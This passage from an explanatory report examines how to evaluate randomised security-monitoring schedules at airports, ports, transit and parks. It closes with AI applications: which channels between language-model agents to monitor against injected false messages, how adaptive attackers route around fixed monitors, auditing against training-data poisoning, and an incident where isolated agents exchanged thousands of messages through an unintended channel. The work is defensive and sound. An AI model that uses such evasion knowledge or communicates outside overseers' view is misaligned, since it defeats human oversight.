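An attack found by searching has the same limitation, since it gives only a lower bound on the policy's worst-case loss. Suppose a search finds a loss of 7.5 under uniform monitoring and 5 under a new allocation. The true worst-case losses could be 7.5 and 9 if the search missed the most damaging attack on the new allocation.

Equal effort does not prevent this. In the poker tests described earlier, the exploitability estimates from Timbers and colleagues' learned attacker were 1.50 for a player who always folds and 1.61 for one who always calls, so the two seemed almost equally exploitable. The true figures were 1.50 and 2.33. The best attack may be especially hard to find against an optimised allocation, because a good allocation leaves no target that stands out, while under uniform monitoring the most valuable target is the obvious one to attack.

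To prove a gain, the defender needs a lower bound for one policy and an upper bound for the other:

gain over uniform ≥ (lower bound on uniform's loss) − (upper bound on the allocator's loss)

If the right-hand side is positive, the allocator is better. Any successful attack on uniform monitoring, even a poor one, provides the lower bound. Suppose the search finds only the attack on the target worth 6, which earns 4.5 under uniform monitoring. An exact calculation shows that the best allocation never loses more than 3.75 on average, so the defender has proved a gain of at least 0.75. Finding the attack on the top target would prove the full gain of 3.75.

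The upper bound is harder to get, and it has to be reasonably tight. Assuming that the attacker sees the realised placement gives a valid upper bound of 7.5 on the loss under the best allocation. But uniform monitoring loses 7.5 to an ordinary attacker, so this bound can't show that the best allocation improves on it.

Proving that an allocator is worse than uniform monitoring can be much easier than proving that it is better. In the standard model, uniform monitoring never loses more than (1 − m/n) times the highest target value, so a single attack that makes the allocator lose more than this is enough to prove that it is worse.

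In many real systems, nobody can calculate a useful upper bound, so the defender can report only the largest loss found and how much effort went into finding it. She can make this evidence more convincing by trying each attack found against one policy on all the other policies, which takes little extra work and may raise some of the lower bounds. If the loss was still rising when the search ended, the search was too short. She can also plant a weakness in a copy of the allocator, such as a valuable target that it never covers, and check whether the search finds it. If it doesn't, it has probably missed other weaknesses too.

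### Scoring and reporting

The worst-case loss measures how a policy does against the most capable attacker in the test, while the average loss measures how it does against a stated mixture of attackers. The two can give very different impressions of a policy. Against the random attacker described earlier, for example, the best allocation gains only 0.88. A report should also give the cost of each policy, including false alarms, and could give the equivalent budget, which expresses the gain in extra monitors.

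Somebody also has to decide whether each attack succeeded. In tests of AI systems, this judge is often another language model, and its mistakes can create a difference between policies where none exists. Suppose the true success rate is α. If the judge counts a share t of the real successes as successes, and also a share f of the failures, the measured rate will average

tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates average 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. The judge has t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the first system, and t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the second.

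One recommendation is to report the judge's error rates separately for each system. In a monitoring trial, people could check a sample of outcomes under each policy to estimate the judge's true positive rate, t, and false positive rate, f. Subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing the result by t − f then recovers the true rate, apart from random error.

### Choosing the worst attack from noisy results

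Suppose an analyst runs each attack on the best allocation 100 times and reports the highest average loss. The true average loss is 3.75 for each of the top two targets, but chance will usually push one of the measured averages above that, so the reported figure will average about 3.98. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the largest of several unbiased estimates is on average at least as high as the true maximum, and usually higher.

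This bias is negligible under uniform monitoring, where the attack on the top target has a much higher average than the others. The best allocation brings the targets' averages close together, so taking the highest one makes that allocation look worse than it is. Its gain would come out at about 3.52 instead of 3.75.

The usual remedy is to choose the attack on one batch of runs and score it on another, so that luck in the first batch has no effect on the score. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, first trains an attacker against a fixed program, then has the two play repeatedly to measure the attacker's winnings. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes a refinement that reduces noise by swapping the two batches and averaging the results.

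Using two batches can make the estimate too low, because the analyst may pick the wrong attack from the first. Under proportional coverage, the best two attacks truly earn 5 and 4.2. With 100 runs of each, the analyst would pick the wrong one about 8% of the time, and the two-batch estimate would average 4.94. Taking the highest average from a single batch would give about 5.02, which is closer to the true value of 5. As van Hasselt explains, no method is unbiased in every case.

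The two methods err in opposite directions, so a cautious analyst can use two batches for uniform monitoring and the highest average for the new allocation. The difference will then understate the gain on average. This works only if she tests every attack that could be the best one against the new allocation, as she can in the four-target example. If she ran each attack 400 times there and the averages happened to match the true values, she could claim with 95% confidence that the gain is at least about 2.7, after allowing for random error in all the averages.

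The choice of allocator can introduce the same kind of bias. If researchers try ten versions and report the one with the smallest loss, its low loss is probably due partly to luck. They need to test that version on fresh runs before comparing it with uniform monitoring.

### How many runs

Suppose attacks succeed 55% of the time under uniform monitoring and 48% under a new allocation. The usual standards for telling two such rates apart, which are also the defaults in Stata's *power twoproportions*, are a 5% significance level and 80% power. This means that the test wrongly reports a difference in 5% of trials when there is none, and finds a real difference of the stated size in 80% of trials. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, each policy needs approximately

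n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which is about 800 runs here. With only 100 runs per policy, the test would find the difference about one time in six. A gap half as wide would need about four times as many runs, or 3,200 per policy. Large gains need far fewer. To tell apart the losses of 7.5 and 3.75 in the four-target example, about 24 runs per policy are enough if the attacker strikes the top target each time.

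These figures assume independent runs. If the analyst gets 800 runs by repeating 40 tasks 20 times each, and half the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks, the 800 runs give about as much information as 76 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, reports that the correct margin of error can be more than three times the usual one when a test repeats the same items. Offsetting a margin three times as wide would take nine times as many runs.

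The analyst needs fewer runs if both policies are tested on the same tasks and the results are compared task by task, since some tasks are easier to attack under any policy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas for such paired comparisons, including for related groups of tasks. If the outcomes under the two policies have a correlation of 0.5, about 400 tasks are enough instead of 800. The attacker still has to adapt to each policy separately, so only the tasks should be the same.

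Training an attacker also involves chance, so a policy may look safe because its one attacker happened to learn badly. More runs with that same trained attacker do not reduce this error. The analyst should therefore train several attackers from scratch against each policy, pick the strongest using one batch of runs, and score it on a separate batch.

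## Evidence from airports, ports, transit and wildlife protection

A trial comparing two monitoring policies may need hundreds of attacks under each to detect a difference, and an airport may go decades without an attack. Agencies that use security games have therefore judged them mostly by other means. The table lists five systems that Tambe and his colleagues built, the practice each replaced, and the main comparison its developers report.

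| System | What it allocates | Earlier practice | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR, Los Angeles airport, from 2007 | Vehicle checkpoints and dog teams | A repeating sequence of checkpoints | Calculated payoff against uniform monitoring |
| IRIS, Federal Air Marshals, from 2009 | Marshals on international flights | Schedules by human experts | Six months against an expert scheduler |
| PROTECT, US Coast Guard, from 2011 | Patrol boats in ports | Schedules made by hand | Calculated payoff against earlier patrols |
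| TRUSTS, Los Angeles Metro, tested in 2013 | Fare inspections | Schedules made by hand | 21-day field trial |
| PAWS, wildlife parks in Africa and Asia | Ranger patrols | Existing patrol plans | Snares found in high-risk and low-risk areas |

Only ARMOR's comparison is clearly with uniform monitoring, and it is a calculation rather than a trial.

### Why prevented attacks are hard to count

The airport police would most like to know how many attacks ARMOR has prevented. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), some of whom also worked on ARMOR, explain in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* why nobody can measure this. The police know how many attempts they catch, but not what share, because somebody who drives a weapon past a checkpoint unnoticed leaves no record. A good defence also deters some people, and nobody can count them without knowing what they would otherwise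 have done.

Better detection and deterrence can cancel out in arrest records. If 100 people a year try to bring weapons into an airport and the police catch 5% of them, the records show five arrests. A better schedule might deter half of those people and help the police catch 10% of the rest, which is still five arrests. Some of the people deterred might go to another airport. Taylor and colleagues would count this as a success for Los Angeles, whose police protect only one airport, but it may be no gain for the country.

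Switching the system off on some days would allow a direct comparison, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. Airports also keep much of the relevant data secret. The researchers recommend combining several imperfect measures, each of which they rate for accuracy and cost. Calculations from the model are cheap and precise but depend on its assumptions. A *red team*, whose members play the attackers, tests the real defences, but its members could be hurt by guards who do not know about the exercise, and a single exercise may be unrepresentative.

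One of their cheaper suggestions is to compare the number of suspects stopped at checkpoints with the number stopped by other methods at the same airport. If only checkpoint stops rose after the airport began using ARMOR, a general increase in crime would be unlikely to explain the change. When they wrote, the airport did not release these figures to researchers.

### Payoffs calculated from the model

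Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, calculated the police's expected payoff from ARMOR's schedules and from uniform random ones. In one case with a single checkpoint and two attacker types, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, the expected payoff was −1.72 under ARMOR and −2.11 under uniform monitoring. The difference was much larger for dog teams. On one Friday, the expected payoff was −1.47 for six teams under uniform monitoring, 1.37 for three teams under ARMOR and 4.50 for six teams under ARMOR. By this calculation, uniform monitoring would need more than six dog teams to match three under ARMOR.

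These figures cannot show that ARMOR is better than uniform monitoring, because they score both schedules by the same model payoff that ARMOR's solver maximizes. The solver could have picked uniform monitoring, so uniform monitoring can never score higher. The two tied in some cases with two or three checkpoints, where one type of attacker preferred to stay away under either policy. Only the size of the gain is informative, and it depends on payoffs that the researchers obtained by questioning security experts.

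Taylor and colleagues tested how much those payoffs matter by quadrupling all the police's losses from successful attacks. ARMOR's strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. The test left the attacker's payoffs unchanged, and the optimal coverage depends mainly on those, so the result is only limited evidence that the strategy is robust. The researchers acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can lead to arbitrary changes in the schedule. They also varied how the attacker chooses among equally attractive targets, running 161 trials for each number of dog teams from one to six. The police did about equally well whether he chose the target that was best for them, the one that was worst for them, or one at random.

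Tambe's lecture slides *Game Theory and Security* (2022) report a 350% increase in the Coast Guard's expected payoff at Boston from PROTECT. This percentage is hard to interpret because the payoffs in a game have no natural zero. A rise from 1 to 4.5, for example, is a 350% increase. Adding 10 points to every payoff would leave the optimal strategies unchanged, but the payoff would then rise from 11 to 14.5, an increase of only 32%.

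Laboratory games avoid this circularity because real people choose the attacks. Taylor and colleagues report that ARMOR's schedules beat uniform monitoring in every version of the pirate game they had tried, often by a large margin. The later analysis of the pirate experiments described earlier reached a more cautious conclusion about that advantage.

### The judgement of experts

According to Tambe, ARMOR and IRIS each needed six months of evaluation. Senior officers of the Los Angeles airport police praised ARMOR publicly, one of them before Congress. Taylor and colleagues report that a group of Israeli transport security experts considered ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences. Taylor and colleagues accept that such reviews cannot quantify the benefit, but argue that experts would probably notice an obvious fault.

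Experts would find it much harder to see whether a random schedule has the right weights. Pita and colleagues report how often ARMOR used each of five checkpoints during one shift over two weeks, and their percentages fit 21 placements a week. In the first week, ARMOR used the checkpoints 7, 1, 7, 0 and 6 times. In the second, the counts were 4, 5, 5, 3 and 4, which looks just like uniform monitoring. An expert who saw only the second week could reasonably conclude that the software ignored the targets' value.

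Tambe's slides report that the IRIS software outperformed an expert human scheduler over six months, and cite a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The comparison concerned how well the schedules covered the flights and how unpredictable they were. It is unknown whether they stopped any hijackings. Perrault and colleagues add that the Transportation Security Administration evaluated IRIS independently and found it useful. The air marshals who use IRIS belong to that agency, so its evaluation was independent of the developers but not of the users.

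The GAO returned to the subject in 2016 with a report on the air marshals whose title includes "Actions Needed to Better Incorporate Risk in Deployment Strategy" (cited in Farrow and von Winterfeldt, 2020, *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*). By then the service had used IRIS for about seven years. The title is not necessarily a criticism of the software, because IRIS schedules marshals on international flights, and a deployment strategy also has to divide them between international and domestic ones. The service could therefore have an optimal schedule for international flights and still allocate its whole budget badly.

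*Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, reports that the Coast Guard had a team of mock attackers analyse PROTECT. Unlike recorded attacks, mock attackers can adapt to a new defence. But they still have to guess what a real attacker would want and notice, and the defender's estimates of the targets' values rest on similar guesses.

### Before and after

The Los Angeles police reported a significant increase in gun and drug seizures after ARMOR was introduced, according to Perrault and colleagues. In January 2009 alone, seven stops uncovered firearms and led to five arrests. One stop uncovered 22 guns. Taylor and colleagues find this evidence encouraging but inconclusive, and Pita and colleagues caution that earlier arrests did not come from a controlled experiment. Some of the people caught with guns may also have had no plan to attack the airport.

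Other things changed when the police adopted ARMOR. Until then, they had staffed one checkpoint a day and left it in the same place all day. They then received a larger budget, staffed several checkpoints and moved them during the day. More checkpoints should find more guns under almost any schedule.

Comparing ARMOR with the old checkpoint routine would not reveal its gain over uniform monitoring, even if nothing else had changed. The old routine was predictable and ignored which roads led to the most important targets. ARMOR corrected both faults at once, so seizure records cannot separate the two effects. In the four-target example, the best allocation loses 6.25 less than a known rota. Randomising accounts for 2.5 of this improvement and weighting the targets for the other 3.75.

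The Coast Guard's figures are a little better in this respect. Perrault and colleagues say that the Coast Guard reported more illicit activity in port after it adopted PROTECT, with no additional boats or crews. It also released data showing that its patrols had become less predictable. However, reported offences could have risen because crime rose, and most offences that patrol boats find are not the terrorist attacks PROTECT was designed to prevent.

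### The Los Angeles Metro trial

Researchers had many more offenders to study in fare evasion than in terrorism. Passengers on the Los Angeles Metro had to buy tickets, but no barriers stopped those who didn't. Tambe and colleagues put daily ridership at about 300,000 and cite an estimate of $5.6 million a year in lost fares. Sheriff's deputies inspected tickets on trains and at stations, and schedulers planned their patrols by hand, accounting for train times, changes between trains and the length of each shift.

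TRUSTS treats passengers as the attackers. They learn how likely an inspection is on their journey and then decide whether to buy a ticket. The sheriff's department chooses the random patrols that bring in the most money from tickets and fines combined, so, as in the parking study, it benefits both from catching fare evaders and from persuading people to pay.

The first version failed in practice because its schedules specified which trains deputies should catch and when, so a late train or a medical emergency could make the rest of the plan impossible. The researchers rebuilt it as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. The new plan gives an instruction for each place and time the deputies might be in, so they can resume a sensible patrol after an interruption.

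The researchers tested the new version over 21 days in 2013. Perrault and colleagues report that it produced significantly more captures, warnings and violations than the status quo. In slides, Tambe reports all three per 30 minutes of patrol and describes the conditions as identical. This is much better evidence than the airport seizures, because the trial had a comparison group, used real offenders and adjusted for deputies' patrol time.

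It is uncertain whether the TRUSTS trial demonstrates a gain over uniform monitoring. Perrault and colleagues call the comparison policy the status quo, and Tambe labels it "Baseline + Expert", which suggests a basic schedule combined with human judgement. Neither label shows whether the basic schedule was uniform. If it was, and the expert's changes helped, the trial compared TRUSTS with something better than plain uniform monitoring.

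If only the TRUSTS patrols came with instructions for what to do after an interruption, some of the extra captures may have come from deputies wasting less time rather than from how the patrols weighted trains and stations. A trial could separate the two effects by giving deputies a uniform random plan with the same kind of instructions.

Twenty-one days also gave passengers very little time to adapt. Regular fare evaders had probably learned something about the old patrols, and during the trial they had no easy way to tell which policy was in force. Their behaviour was therefore closer to a response to the old patrols than to a best response to the new ones, which probably favoured the new schedules. Over a year, evaders would learn the new pattern. Captures might then fall because evaders had found the gaps or because they had started buying tickets. To distinguish these, the sheriff's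 department would need to measure ticket sales as well as captures, preferably while using each policy on a different line for months.

### Ranger patrols and snares

In some parks, poaching produces even more data than fare evasion does, although much of it is unreliable. Perrault and colleagues give the example of Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, which at one point had 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres, or roughly one per 65 square kilometres. The rangers remove more than a thousand snares a year and record where they found them.

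PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) has three parts. The first divides a park into one-kilometre squares and predicts how likely rangers are to find snares in each, using past patrols, animal density, slope and other features. The second chooses the patrols that should find the most snares when every patrol must start and finish at a post and can cover only a limited distance. The third fits the patrols to ground that people can walk over.

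The early poacher model described above lost accuracy because rangers miss some snares, especially in squares they cross quickly. Later versions of PAWS therefore train a separate predictor for each level of patrol effort and combine the results, which improved accuracy.

The first field test sent rangers to two nine-square-kilometre areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda, that the model rated as risky but rangers had seldom visited. In a month they found three sets of snares, more than in 91% of earlier months. Tambe's slides list a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares. The result was promising, but the test had no comparison areas, so rangers might have found snares in other neglected areas too.

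In the next test, rangers spent eight months patrolling 27 areas that the model had classed as high or low threat. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-threat areas as in the low-threat ones. Because the count is per kilometre, more patrolling in the high-threat areas would not by itself explain the difference, so this is good evidence that the predictions work. Perrault and colleagues say that later experiments elsewhere confirmed that the model could identify hotspots. Tambe's slides show tests with 24 areas in each of three parks, including Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia.

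The tenfold difference is larger than the gain over uniform patrolling, because uniform patrols also visit the high-threat areas. Suppose rangers find 10 snares per 100 kilometres in high-threat areas and 1 in low-threat areas. If half of the park is high threat, uniform patrols find 5.5 on average, and patrols that go only to high-threat areas find 1.8 times as many. If only a tenth of the park is high threat, uniform patrols find 1.9, and the targeted patrols find 5.3 times as many. The ratio approaches ten only when high-threat areas make up a very small share of the park.

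This calculation assumes that poachers stay where they are. If rangers visited only the high-threat areas, poachers would have a reason to move to the others, and the predictions would go out of date. The second part of PAWS is meant to deal with this by choosing patrols that account for how poachers respond. Comparing snares in high-threat and low-threat areas does not test that part, because rangers would have found the same difference if they had planned their patrols from a simple map of predicted risk.

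To test the whole system, researchers would randomly assign areas or months to PAWS patrols or uniform patrols, keep the distance walked the same, and continue long enough for poachers to respond. They would also need a measure other than the number of snares rangers find, because that number will eventually fall whether patrols deter poachers or search the wrong places. Wildlife surveys could help distinguish the two, although animal numbers change slowly and for reasons other than poaching.

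The before-and-after figures from Srepok have the same weakness. According to Tambe's slides, rangers found 101 snares a month in 2018, 521 a month with PAWS in 2019, and 1,000 in March 2021 alone. Better predictions are a plausible cause of the increase, given the earlier tests. But rangers may also have patrolled more, or poachers may have set more snares, which would mean more danger for the animals.

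### When people do not follow the schedule

A schedule protects a target only if people carry it out. The Metro's interruptions were accidental, but staff can also change a schedule on purpose. Pita and colleagues let the airport police force or forbid a checkpoint at a given time, since officers may have intelligence that the software lacks. These changes can make the schedule predictable. In the earlier three-site example, ARMOR covers A and B together 70% of the time. If officers always forbid a checkpoint at C, the software has to choose A and B every time, and an attacker can always strike C safely. ARMOR warns officers when they forbid a likely combination or force an unlikely one, but it does not overrule them.

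Overrides do more harm when the attacker can foresee them. In the four-target example, suppose officers override one shift in five at random and send the monitor to the target worth 10. Coverage of that target rises from 0.625 to 0.70, coverage of the target worth 6 falls to 0.30, and the worst-case loss rises only from 3.75 to 4.2. If they instead do this whenever an important visitor arrives, and the attacker knows about the visits, he can wait for one and attack the target worth 6, which is certain to be unmonitored.

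Taylor and colleagues report that the airport police did not modify ARMOR's recommendations in practice, and take this as a sign of confidence. It could also mean that changing the schedule was more trouble than following it. Either way, the police followed the probabilities the software had chosen, and any evaluation of the deployed system has to assume that they did.

According to Pita and colleagues, officers objected that the researchers had planned the first version of the dog patrols in too much detail, and preferred a looser schedule that left them room to respond to events. The model does not account for the habits people tend to fall into when they fill in the details themselves. If a schedule specifies only "Terminal 3 this morning" and the dog team always starts at the same door, an observant attacker can learn which door that is.

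Nobody can sensibly judge the value of thousands of individual flights every day, so IRIS, the system that schedules air marshals, calculates the values from attributes such as the number of passengers and the places a flight connects. However, a badly chosen weight for one attribute can distort the values of many flights at once.

Some projects never reached regular use. After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, Tambe's group developed a method that could place 15 checkpoints on a network of 20,000 roads in under 20 minutes, and in 2016 it presented the work to India's national police academy. Tambe says the project went wrong because the researchers had not worked closely enough with the police to earn their trust. GUARDS, a system for choosing among hundreds of security activities inside airports, went through tests at an undisclosed airport, with a national rollout planned if they succeeded.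 In a later overview, An and Tambe list it only as a system the Transportation Security Administration had "earlier tested".

The systems that entered service were used for years. The Los Angeles police used ARMOR for about a decade, according to Perrault and colleagues, and Tambe dates PROTECT from 2011 to 2017. Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reported that the Coast Guard was using PROTECT in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston and considering wider deployment. By then ARMOR had moved to Armorway, a company run by Tambe's former students. Air marshals were still using IRIS in 2020, and the developers of PAWS were adding it to SMART, patrol software that more than 800 protected areas had adopted, though not all of them necessarily use PAWS's predictions.

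Long use of a system is evidence that it is practical and that its users value it. It is weaker evidence that the system improves security, because an agency may keep it mainly to save staff the work of writing schedules. The Los Angeles police named this saving as one of ARMOR's benefits.

### The savings claim

Harvard's Mittal South Asia Institute (March 2022) credited Tambe's security games with saving US agencies more than $100 million. The claim probably comes from benefit-cost studies by CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California funded by the Department of Homeland Security. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*. The net benefits in the table are median estimates after subtracting costs, which are in 2017 dollars.

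| System | Cost | Median net benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.75 million | $529.8 million | $304 |
| PROTECT | $0.71 million | $35.5 million | $51 |
| ARMOR | $1.06 million | $29.0 million | $28 |

ARMOR and PROTECT together account for only about $64 million, so on these figures a total above $100 million has to include IRIS, the air marshals' system. IRIS brings the total to $594 million and contributes 89% of it, so the claim depends heavily on the system the public knows least about.

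"Savings" is also an imprecise word for these benefits. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues classify ARMOR's benefit as cost savings but PROTECT's as a reduction in vulnerability. Making a port less vulnerable reduces the expected cost of attacks that may never happen, but this reduction does not appear as money saved in the Coast Guard's accounts.

Farrow and von Winterfeldt studied the airport patrols and the air marshals in more detail. They conclude that an analyst can value a relative increase in security without knowing the absolute level if a "rationality assumption" holds, presumably that an agency spends money on security only when it considers the security worth the price. For example, if an agency pays $100 million a year for patrols and a new schedule makes them 5% more effective, the improvement is worth about $5 million a year. The same percentage improvement would therefore be worth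 more in a service with a larger budget. The percentage still has to come from a model or an expert, and Farrow and von Winterfeldt report large uncertainties about how much the systems reduced risk.

The cost estimates are probably more reliable than the benefit estimates. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2020), which applies a similar method to ten products for the Coast Guard, counts costs from basic research to implementation. Even if the true benefits of ARMOR were a tenth of the estimate, they would still be almost three times its cost. Inexpensive software can be worth buying even if it improves security only slightly, and this is also true of a program that picks targets uniformly at random.

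These studies were not independent, because Homeland Security paid for them and had also supported research on ARMOR through CREATE. The centre carried out 25 such studies of selected research products, including the three in the table, and found that the benefits exceeded the costs in every one. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues say that peer reviewers responded favourably to the studies. They also say that such studies can provide order-of-magnitude estimates, and that performance before the new product arrived is one of the hardest things to estimate.

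## Evidence from AI systems and computer networks

Researchers can run a group of AI agents on their own computers and attack it hundreds of times to compare two monitoring schedules, which is impossible at an airport. Some of these tests compare an allocation directly with uniform monitoring, which the trials at airports and ports rarely did. However, the researchers invent the attacks, and the systems are small.

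### Ranking the channels between agents

Li and colleagues built MESA to decide which message channels a defender should monitor in a group of language-model agents. In their main test, five or six agents handle customer-service cases, such as requests for refunds. One agent sees the customer records and another the company's policies, so each relies on what the others tell it. The researchers attacked a channel by replacing its messages with plausible but false ones. An attack succeeded if it made the agents mishandle a case they had otherwise got right. On average, a fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks.

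MESA looks for these channels without using attack data. It ranks the network's channels on eight measures and averages the ranks. Six of the measures describe a channel's position in the network, such as how many of the shortest routes between agents pass through it. The other two measure how far accuracy dropped in trial runs when the researchers cut the channel or replaced its messages with empty filler.

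To test whether the ranking helps, the researchers added a detector that compares each message on a monitored channel with the receiver's other evidence and withholds the message if the two conflict. The uniform monitoring baseline is random placement, averaged over five draws.

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% in the ranking | 32.2% | 93.3% |
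| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| Top 40% in the ranking | 33.1% | 92.0% |
| Random 40% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

The detector stops only about a third of attacks even when it reads every channel. With the ranking, reading a fifth of the channels stops nearly as many. Linear interpolation between the last two figures for random placement suggests that it would need about 90% of the channels to do as well.

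The estimates are rough because they come from only ten combinations of model and network layout. The 95% intervals run from 21.0% to 44.2% for ranked placement and from 0.1% to 29.4% for random placement. The budgets were also not quite equal. Ranked placement called the detector 6% more often and took 40% longer to run.

Ranked placement also did more damage to ordinary work than random placement did. Its false-alarm rate was no higher, so the extra damage probably arose because withholding a genuine message does more harm on an important channel. If 1% of 10,000 cases came under an attack that would otherwise succeed, ranked placement would stop about 18 more attacks than random placement but cause about 400 more ordinary mistakes. It would be the better choice only if a successful attack did more than about 22 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

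These figures are averages rather than worst cases. Most of the tests, apparently including this one, attack each channel in turn, as an attacker choosing at random would.

### When the attacker adapts

Li and colleagues also tested two kinds of attacker who use the ranking themselves. The defender protects two channels and the attacker corrupts three. One attacker knows only the ranking. The other adapts to the defender's allocation. If the defence is fixed, this attacker knows which two channels it protects. If the defender draws the channels at random, this attacker knows the rule for the draw but not its result. The table shows the attack success rate.

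| Channels protected | Attacker knows the ranking | Attacker adapts to the allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Any two, with equal probability | 14.7% | 55.0% |
| Two of the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| Two of the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| The top one, and another from the top three | 12.8% | 59.4% |
| The top one, and another from the top four | 10.0% | 55.3% |

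The fixed defence does best when the attacker knows only the ranking of the channels, because he attacks the top three and the defender is protecting two of them. It does worse than uniform monitoring when he knows which two she protects, because he attacks the next three and her monitors detect nothing. A fixed monitor beat uniform monitoring in the four-target example, but here the next few channels are evidently almost as useful to the attacker as the top two.

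Choosing at random which channels to protect helps only if it leaves the attacker few good channels that are certain to be open. In a ring of five channels, drawing two from the three most damaging always leaves the other two open. An attacker who uses those two and one of the top three has 2.33 unprotected channels on average. Drawing from the top four reduces this to 2, and uniform choice reduces it to 1.8. But in a network of eight channels, uniform choice protects each of the most damaging channels only a quarter of the time. Drawing from the top four protects each of them half the time, and only the four least damaging channels are certain to be open.

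The top-four rule's 7.2-point lead over uniform choice is weak evidence. The averages cover two models and three layouts, with three random draws for each. One layout is a chain with only four channels, where drawing from the top four is the same as uniform choice, so any real difference must come from the other two. If each case ran once per draw, there were at most 360 runs per policy, less than half the number of independent runs needed to detect such a difference reliably. The top-four rule was also the best of four sampling rules that the researchers tried, so luck may have inflated its lead. The 3.3-point difference between the fixed defence and uniform choice is even less certain.

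None of these figures measures an exploitability gap. MESA is a ranking method, and sampling uniformly from the top of a ranking is not an equilibrium strategy, whereas the strategy calculated for Lanier and colleagues' game between language-model agents is.

### When the channels are redundant

MESA's ranking is much less useful when agents can get the same information from several places. In customer service, attacks on a single channel succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents worked in a chain, but only about 10% when every agent could message every other. In a software-writing test where all the agents saw the same specification and could check messages against it, the top 10% or 20% of the ranking covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful attacks than a random choice did.

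This is what the earlier formulas predict for targets of nearly equal value. But MESA may also have missed some important channels. In the software test, a ranking based on the attacks that had succeeded covered far more of those attacks than MESA's ranking did. Some of that lead is probably luck, because the same results were used to build and test the ranking.

The most damaging channels are also harder for an outsider to reach, because they start from internal agents that the outsider would first have to take over. When Li and colleagues limited the attacker to channels within reach, protecting the highest-ranked of these reduced the attacker's success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in a layout where all messages pass through a central agent. The same protection made no visible difference in three of the other five layouts.

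A defender can rank only the channels it knows about, so a ranking can miss unintended ones. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes an example from July 2026, when OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another during security tests. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unintended message board inside a package manager, a tool for installing software.

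### Security games for auditing AI

Kim and colleagues, who include Tambe, propose using security games at three stages of an AI system's life.

| Stage | Targets | What the defender allocates | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pieces of human feedback | Audits | Someone who corrupts the feedback |
| Evaluation | Fields such as coding, medicine and law | Human reviewers and weaker AI models | Someone who exploits lightly checked fields, or chance |
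| Deployment | Tasks | AI models that differ in cost and reliability | Someone who writes malicious prompts, or chance |

The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments, and it describes several difficulties. The greatest is estimating the payoffs. Airport police can at least say which terminal matters most to them, but an auditor valuing a piece of training feedback has to estimate how much corrupting it would change the finished model, using noisy data that changes over time and comes from people who may be colluding. For evaluation, the values should reflect rare disasters rather than average errors. For deployment, the defender has to learn how each model fails while it is in use, and the range of possible tasks has no clear limit. While the estimates are this poor, a defender should probably keep some coverage on everything.

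Other difficulties concern the structure of the game. Human and AI reviewers make different kinds of mistakes, so one cannot simply replace the other. Many tasks have several steps, and it is unclear whether to treat each step or the whole task as the target. Attackers may also see only part of the auditing policy, although Kim and colleagues defend the usual assumption of a well-informed attacker as the cautious choice.

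Data poisoning also differs from an attack on one terminal because the attacker has to corrupt many items. Kim and colleagues cite research in which about 250 poisoned examples were enough to affect a model, however large the model and its training data. An auditor who checks 1% of the data, chosen uniformly at random, and recognises any poisoned example she sees will find at least one of the 250 with probability 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If one example is enough to trace the attacker, uniform auditing is already a strong defence. If she has to remove the poison herself, it is a poor defence, because she will miss about 247 of the 250 examples.

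The best allocation against an informed attacker is not the best one against random failures, so a defender who is worried only about accidental failures should estimate how often they happen and put her reviewers where they prevent the most harm.

### Auditing many agents

A security game usually has one attacker, who chooses among targets. An auditor may instead face thousands of people or programs, each deciding whether to break a rule. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an agency that pays benefits based on what applicants claim about themselves. The agency announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim and penalises anyone it catches lying.

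If a false claim k brings a payment of pay_k and a penalty of pen_k when an audit exposes it, the audit probability that holds the liar's expected gain to u is

p_k = (pay_k − u) / pen_k

ORIGAMI uses the same coverage formula, where the penalty is the difference between the attacker's two payoffs. Suppose claims pay 10, 6 or 3 and the penalty is always 20. To keep the gain from lying at 2, the agency must audit 40% of the largest claims, 20% of the middle ones and 5% of the smallest. Anyone entitled to more than 2 then does better by telling the truth.

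Das and colleagues point out that their problem differs from security games in how the budget scales. The number of audits grows with the number of claims, so these rates require 650 audits for 1,000 claims of each size and 6,500 for 10,000 of each. In a security game, the resources needed to guard a target do not grow with the number of attackers. A dog team at a terminal, for example, covers everyone who comes through.

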